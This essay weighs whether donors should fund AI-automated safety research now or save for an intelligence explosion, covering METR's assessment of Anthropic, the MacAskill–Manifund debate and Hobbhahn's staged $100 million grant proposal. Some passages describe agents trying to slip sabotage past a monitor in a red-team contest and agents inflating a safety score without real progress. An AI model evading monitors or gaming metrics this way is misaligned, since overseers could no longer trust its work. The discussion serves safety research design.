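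METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what outside evaluators can add. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. METR could include unreleased models in its analysis, but it didn't find that Anthropic had been hiding a very different number, since the estimate published six weeks earlier was a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

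Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered the most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers have to take much on trust, and a bigger grant to METR wouldn't change that unless Anthropic also agreed to better terms.

Donors can also fund research that companies have little reason to do. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical research is less likely than experiments to happen without outside money, so funding it adds more. The same goes for research that might show a profitable product is unsafe or help governments enforce a slowdown.

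Unfortunately, AI labour is often worst at this kind of research, and companies can easily set their own agents to work on the problems it does best. A purchase with an excellent cost per result may therefore be a poor one if companies would have done the work anyway. The research where outside money would add the most may also be the research that most needs human judgement.

Donors can still add something by funding published methods, because every developer can use them, even if one company would have done the same research privately. Developers' safety practices vary a lot. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A cheap method that barely reduces a model's usefulness might help even a company that does little safety research, but a free method won't help much if the company doesn't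 care enough to adopt it.

### How safety money could speed up capabilities

A donor who buys tokens from an AI company also gives it revenue. Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Another $100 million would be about 0.15% of that.

Gan's model can turn this into a rough delay or speedup. It assumes that capabilities research speeds up with the square root of its compute, and that a company takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If an extra $100 million a year raised Anthropic's research compute by the full 0.15%, it would shorten the 18 months by about six hours. An extra $10 billion a year, raising research compute by 15%, would shorten them by about three and a half weeks. Both reductions are probably too high, because the company has to spend some of the revenue on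 serving the donor.

So this drawback seems easy to outweigh for an ordinary grant, but not for a donor who plans to spend billions with one company. Running open-weight models on rented chips sends the money to chip owners instead. While chips are scarce, renting them may even leave fewer for capabilities research, though higher rents also encourage suppliers to build more.

A company that receives a grant for its own safety compute could move some of its existing chips from safety to capabilities. Anthropic, for example, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Gan.

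The research may also help capabilities. Making a model do what people want makes it more useful, so companies are likely to deploy it more widely. Scaffolding built for AARs could improve a coding model as easily as it could improve an honesty test. A large AI company would probably gain little from donor-funded scaffolding, but a smaller developer might gain a lot. Donors could ask researchers to publish their alignment methods and keep the general-purpose scaffolding private, though that would make the results harder for others to reproduce.

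## Should donors buy AI research labour now or save for later?

Donors who want to buy AI labour can invest their money now and wait for better models. Some people think the largest donors should do this with nearly all their money.

In Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that donors should spend most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. They described their research as early-stage. MacAskill is a philosopher, and Davidson writes about how quickly AI could advance. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies explosive AI progress.

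### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is investment returns. MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect their money to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in.

The other reason is that the money may be easier to spend well later, since AI systems that could fully replace human workers would remove the hiring bottleneck. A donor could then direct AI researchers towards neglected subjects, such as interpretability, biodefence and population ethics. MacAskill and Davidson also expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when AI can do intellectual work cheaply but large institutions haven't yet adapted. They don't treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a deadline, since there may still be plenty of useful work to fund afterwards.

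The predicted returns are very high. A tenfold gain between August 2026 and the end of 2029 would require growth of about 97% a year. A hundredfold gain is harder to picture for a company that is already huge. It would raise OpenAI's valuation from $1.25 trillion to $125 trillion, roughly what the world economy now produces in a year. That could happen only if AI made the economy much bigger. A donor might still get the same return from a small company or from risky options.

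MacAskill and Davidson themselves raised several doubts about saving. New donors may crowd out those who waited, too much money may attract grifters, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. Donors may also become less generous or change their values while they wait. They could guard against this by irrevocably giving control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution, but then they couldn't correct the plan if it turned out wrong.

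The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because they can give everything to today's best opportunities without using them up.

MacAskill's biggest worry is that learning to give well at a large scale may take a series of real-world attempts that more thinking can't speed up. Suppose a new organisation needs five rounds of trial and adjustment, each with one month of planning and five months of waiting for results. The process would take 30 months, or 25 if AI systems made the planning instantaneous. A donor who started at the beginning of a one-year intelligence explosion would complete only two rounds.

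If MacAskill's worry is right, donors need to start those rounds years before they want to spend most of their money.

### How much will everyone else give?

MacAskill also gave a figure in a draft that Forethought showed to a few people. He estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from August 2026. Forethought doesn't seem to have published the draft. Its newsletter, *ForeWord*, carried the podcast on July 30 but apparently no paper on the subject by mid-November. The 5% therefore comes from a critic's account of unfinished work and may have changed.

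Manifund thought the figure should be 30–50%. If each donor spread their giving evenly from the reply to the end of 2029, MacAskill's donor would give about 1.5% of the budget a year and Manifund's would give 9–15%.

Manifund's main argument is that other donors will get richer too. Many likely donors hold their wealth in AI company shares they can't yet sell. Manifund imagines a donor with $1 billion, who could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding by giving it all now. If the donor waits for the money to grow to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of that year's funding.

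A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also predicted historically large increases in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety.

Manifund's example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving. Without that assumption, a donor whose money has grown tenfold achieves more by waiting if each later dollar does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. Other people's wealth matters only because it reduces how much good an extra dollar does.

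Manifund assumes that the value of a dollar halves whenever total giving doubles. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, similarly estimates that doubling AI safety philanthropy would make the next dollar about half as effective, because funders would have to support weaker teams and less important projects.

But Stein-Perlman expects less competition than Manifund does. He estimates that almost $100 billion is available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from Anthropic, and says another reasonable person estimates about $40 billion. If donors spread $100 billion over ten years, they would give $10 billion a year, or $100 billion a year after tenfold growth.

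If each doubling of total giving halves the value of a dollar, the benefit of waiting is

good from giving later / good from giving now = investment growth × gain from AI labour / growth in total giving

In Manifund's example, total giving grows about 505-fold, from $2 billion to $1,010 billion a year. With Stein-Perlman's smaller pool, it grows 55-fold. The figure for the gain from AI labour comes from the earlier invented example, in which a dollar bought 20 times as much research but did only 3.75 times as much good because of limited access and unsound results.

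| Gain from AI labour | Others give $1 trillion a year | Others give $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 3.75 times | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| 20 times | 0.40 | 3.6 |

The donor should wait if the value is above 1. That happens only with the smaller pool and the full twentyfold gain, so for waiting to be the better choice, the donor would need both good access to models and results that people could trust.

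But the halving rule may understate the value of later spending. It comes from a field that has trouble finding good people and projects, and AI labour is supposed to fix that shortage. If each doubling of total giving reduced the value of a dollar by only 20%, waiting would do about 1.35 times as much good as giving now, even in the top-left cell of the table. So the result depends heavily on whether donors can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI labour before the useful work runs out.

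#### Stein-Perlman's middle position

Stein-Perlman thinks AI labour might be able to absorb almost unlimited money during an intelligence explosion. He calls this very uncertain, however, and says that even if AI labour turns out to be important, donors may not be able to spend the equivalent of $10 billion on it effectively. (His other candidate for absorbing so much money is buying control of distant galaxies after the explosion, which he thinks is worse than today's AI safety grants.)

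He still thinks donors should spend more now. AI safety nonprofits use about $1 billion a year, and he estimates that around 30 times as much money is available as they could use. The remaining opportunities are several times worse than the average grant, but still good. A donor who expects much more funding later should fund those opportunities before it arrives.

Stein-Perlman also believes that good investors can expect to more than double their money every year, although he says his conclusion doesn't rely on this. High returns are usually a reason to save, but they also mean that giving modestly more now takes little away from the total. At a 100% annual return, a fund that pays out $1 billion a year for eight years needs only about $2 billion at the start.

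He expects AI safety giving to reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shareholders can sell freely, which he thinks will be around six months after the company lists its shares. Anthropic was about to list in November 2026, so that would be around the middle of 2027.

One reader of Manifund's reply doubted that donors can count on such returns, arguing that if beating the market were so easy, people should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund answered that some obvious AI investments had done extremely well in the last couple of years, but that it expected philanthropic giving to grow even faster.

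### Would late money still make a difference?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. A comment on Manifund's reply, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by Carol N (2026), quotes him calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argues that by the time the savings have grown, humanity will be dead, will have lost, or will be winning and have plenty of money. In each case, the best chances to influence the outcome will have passed. He also worries that investing in AI speeds up the problem the donor hopes to solve.

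But this list leaves out the period MacAskill cares about most, when AI systems are doing a lot of research and the outcome is still uncertain. Money saved until then could matter a great deal if the period lasts several years. But if it lasts one year, and the donor needs three months to recognise it, three to sell shares and three to arrange access to chips and models, only three months remain for research.

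Carol N thought the disagreement partly reflected different goals. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, some possible futures are far better than others, so steering towards the best of them may be worth more than reducing the risk of extinction. Waiting makes more sense for a donor with that goal than for one who wants alignment research finished before anyone builds a superintelligence.

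MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually hand much of the running of their foundation to an aligned AI system. Manifund replied that people who wait until AI is even better and then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment are more or less letting AI take over. A donor who waits until they can trust an AI system with the whole job may also find that someone has already solved much of the problem.

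The donor could start earlier, with systems that people can supervise but can't yet fully trust. These would still need human reviewers, so they wouldn't completely remove the hiring bottleneck.

#### An older model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how quickly funders should spend. In their model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and can either save it or spend it on research and on influence over AI development. Research and influence both make the world better prepared for AGI. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

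This table gives the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer thought the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Alignment is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–7% |

If AGI is likely by about 2030, even Manifund's 9–15% a year looks low. Saving for later was only occasionally the best plan when AGI was close.

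The model also includes a "fire alarm", a warning of when AGI will arrive that lets the funder spend heavily just beforehand. This is the closest thing in the model to saving for an intelligence explosion. If the funder gets six months' warning and spends 10% of its money in that time, the outcome is 36% better on the model's measure than with no warning. If it gets a year's warning and spends 20%, the outcome is 56% better.

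MacAskill could cite this as evidence that late money is valuable. But to Cook and Corlouer's surprise, the fire alarm also increased how much the funder should spend beforehand. The reason may be that last-minute spending helps most when earlier work has already brought the world near the steep part of the S-curve.

The model assumes that the diminishing returns to spending stay the same over time, so it leaves out MacAskill's best argument, that a dollar could suddenly become able to buy a skilled AI researcher. It also has the community's capital growing by about 20% a year at first, far less than the returns MacAskill and Davidson have in mind. The model therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that having a useful way to spend money at the end isn't necessarily a reason to spend less now.

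### Buying early, in stages

Donors who buy AI labour now could lose a lot of money on research that turns out to be useless. To limit that risk, *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by Marius Hobbhahn, suggests starting with a small grant and releasing much larger ones only if there is evidence that more spending still improves safety. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming.

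| Stage | AI labour and compute | Staff and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the idea scales | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Scale it up | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |
| Scale it up again | $100 million | $8 million | $108 million |

The recipient proposes an automated research pipeline and agrees with the funder in advance what evidence would justify the next grant. By default, the evidence is a graph of a reasonable measure of safety against money spent. At the second stage, for example, the recipient might have to add four points to the graph that show little or no sign of diminishing returns. If the evidence is good, the funder pays quickly, and the third grant may come only a few months after the second.

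Recipients would have to publish enough detail for others to benefit. A successful team might then help AI companies adopt its methods, join one of them, or try to spend $1 billion.

To see what this could cost, suppose a funder makes ten first-stage grants, three of those projects reach the second stage, and one reaches the third. The total is

(10 × $5 million) + (3 × $14 million) + $108 million = $200 million

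The funder commits more than half of that sum only after one project has passed two tests. By then, the funder has spent $92 million finding out which ideas work.

Hobbhahn wants funders to advertise such grants publicly. Applicants are used to cautious funders, so they don't think to ask for $100 million. The entrepreneurs who might run these projects well also have other good options.

Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is one of the most obvious places to start. One group of AI agents would try to get sabotage past a monitoring system while another improved the system. This would keep producing new test cases, and the monitor's success rate would give the agents a measurable target. Another possibility is improving Petri, the auditing tool used in the August AAR study, so that it can generate far more varied and realistic situations. Hobbhahn knows monitoring well, but he discloses that Apollo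 is building a commercial product from its monitoring research, which gives him a reason to favour it.

He is much less sure how to automate conceptual research, although he calls it the holy grail for this kind of grant. In his experience, models are surprisingly bad at producing good ideas about scheming or evaluations, and seem to give any answer rather than a good one. He expects many grants in this area to fail early, and warns that successful ones might also speed up capabilities research.

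#### What if recipients just improve the score?

The obvious objection is that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it (Goodhart's law). A team that needs a rising graph to get $108 million has a strong reason to make it rise, and its AI agents may find ways to do that without improving safety.

Hobbhahn agrees that this could happen. He would look for more robust measures. If every measure failed in this way, he would treat that as useful negative evidence and probably stop the programme.

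That is a good answer if the funder can tell that the measure has failed. Suppose one project in ten works. A working project passes each test 90% of the time, and a useless one passes 20% of the time by exploiting a flaw in the measure. If the two tests have unrelated flaws, about 69% of the projects that pass both tests really work. If both tests use the same flawed measure, a useless project that passes one will probably pass the other, and only about a third of the projects that reach the $108 million stage really work.

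The funder should use a new measure at each stage and keep it secret until the team has finished its work. In the August AAR study, the gains carried over to unseen benchmarks when agents had several benchmarks to work with, but mostly didn't when they had only one.

Even a measure that nobody has exploited can mislead researchers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Forethought in November 2026, pointed out that people might be better at designing training methods that work than at measuring whether they have worked. In that case, choosing the method with the best score could produce a less aligned model than following the researchers' best guess would.

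As one possible measure, Hobbhahn suggests counting the distinct, egregiously misaligned features that an interpretability pipeline finds inside a model, provided a human expert agrees that they are egregious, diverse and high quality. A commenter wasn't sure what this would show, since an aligned model should also have features for recognising terrible behaviour. The same commenter argued that $100 million is a noticeable fraction of all the money available for reducing existential risk from AI, so doing very well on the measure should mean solving a noticeable fraction of the problem, a standard few existing benchmarks would meet.

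Another commenter worried that every organisation would separately try to improve its own measure, and thought small teams would get further by collaborating openly. Hobbhahn's publication rule would help, but only after each team had done the work.

### Who would supervise 4.5 million hours of work?

Tokens and compute cost $22 per agent-hour in the April AAR experiment. At that rate, $100 million buys about 4.5 million agent-hours, enough to run about 520 agents day and night for a year or to repeat the experiment more than 5,500 times.

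Hobbhahn's third grant includes $8 million for everything else. If all of that paid for researchers at $150 an hour, it would buy about 53,000 hours, or one researcher hour for every 85 hours of agent work. In the earlier model of a human bottleneck, the best ratio was one for every 2.6, assuming that the human stage was half the work. Hobbhahn's split would be right in that model only if the human stage were about a thousandth of the work.

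For some kinds of output, that is clearly too little supervision. Suppose the agents write research papers that take 100 agent-hours each, so the donor gets about 45,000 papers. If an expert spends two days on each, the reviews take around 730,000 hours and cost $109 million, more than the agents cost. The reviews would also need about 360 full-time reviewers, more than the entire technical field as 80,000 Hours estimated it in 2022.

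Other outputs are much cheaper to check. If an interpretability pipeline finds 10,000 suspicious features and an expert needs two hours to judge each one, ten people could do the 20,000 hours of work in a year for $3 million. In Hobbhahn's monitoring contest, a computer could do most of the scoring because the researchers know where they planted the sabotage.

This suggests that people should make most of the important choices before the agents start. They need to decide what the pipeline should produce, which results count as progress, and which results an expert will check by hand. In Hobbhahn's design, the recipient and the funder share responsibility for these choices. Funders would therefore need staff who could spot a bad measure of progress in a technical proposal, but by May 2026 the largest funders already had too few people to vet ordinary grants.

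A donor could also spend the money on fewer, harder problems. According to a Forethought essay by James Tillman, some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. If this worked for alignment, $100 million could pay for long attempts at 100 problems instead of short attempts at 45,000, and experts could read all the results. But Tillman expects it to work best where a model can easily recognise small improvements, as in maths or cybersecurity, and they are harder to recognise in much alignment research.

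### What waiting costs and what it gains

Donors who buy AI labour in bulk get more for their money by waiting. Suppose the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold in the next year, roughly in line with the recent trend, and a donor's investments double. The same starting money would then buy ten times as much of the same work. On those numbers, spending $100 million on AI labour today is better only if the results would lose at least 90% of their value by arriving a year later.

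Buying AI research labour now may well be better than saving for later if the research affects how companies train their next models, or if other researchers need it before they can start their own work. This is less likely for a long search that raises a benchmark score by a few points.

Other things, such as practice at running large automated projects, take time to develop, so a donor who waits can't easily buy them later, even with more money. Manifund argues that organisations need years to work out what to do and earn people's trust, and that funders improve by looking back at which grants worked. *we need unhobbled donors* makes the related argument that grants made now determine what later funders can scale up.

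Good evaluations also take time to develop. Cotton-Barratt thinks AI companies will automate experimental alignment research because it needs much the same abilities as capabilities research, so he sees little reason for others to speed it up. But if many cheap experiments are coming, deciding what they should measure becomes more important. He would also build benchmarks that future AI systems could use to improve at conceptual research.

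Saving for later also delays training people to review the work. If there are ten good reviewers today and each reviewer, including the new ones, can train one more every year, there will be 80 in three years. If a donor waits three years before funding any training, there will still be only ten reviewers at that point, however much the donor can pay them.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He divides spending into ordinary donations, investments, and grants that help donors give more money, faster and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last kind will often look best. He also estimates that donors could spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities now. Manifund replies that ordinary donations and preparation are quite similar, since a grant to a young organisation also helps it grow. Much of the gap between 5% and 30–50% may therefore come from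 disagreement about how much preparation donors can buy.

For a donor with $1 billion, MacAskill's 5% is $50 million. That would pay for ten of Hobbhahn's first-stage grants but no follow-up for the projects that succeed. Adding three second-stage grants would bring the total to $92 million, or about 9% of the budget, not including the cost of training reviewers or building independent evaluations. The other $908 million could stay invested until better models arrived or a project passed its tests.
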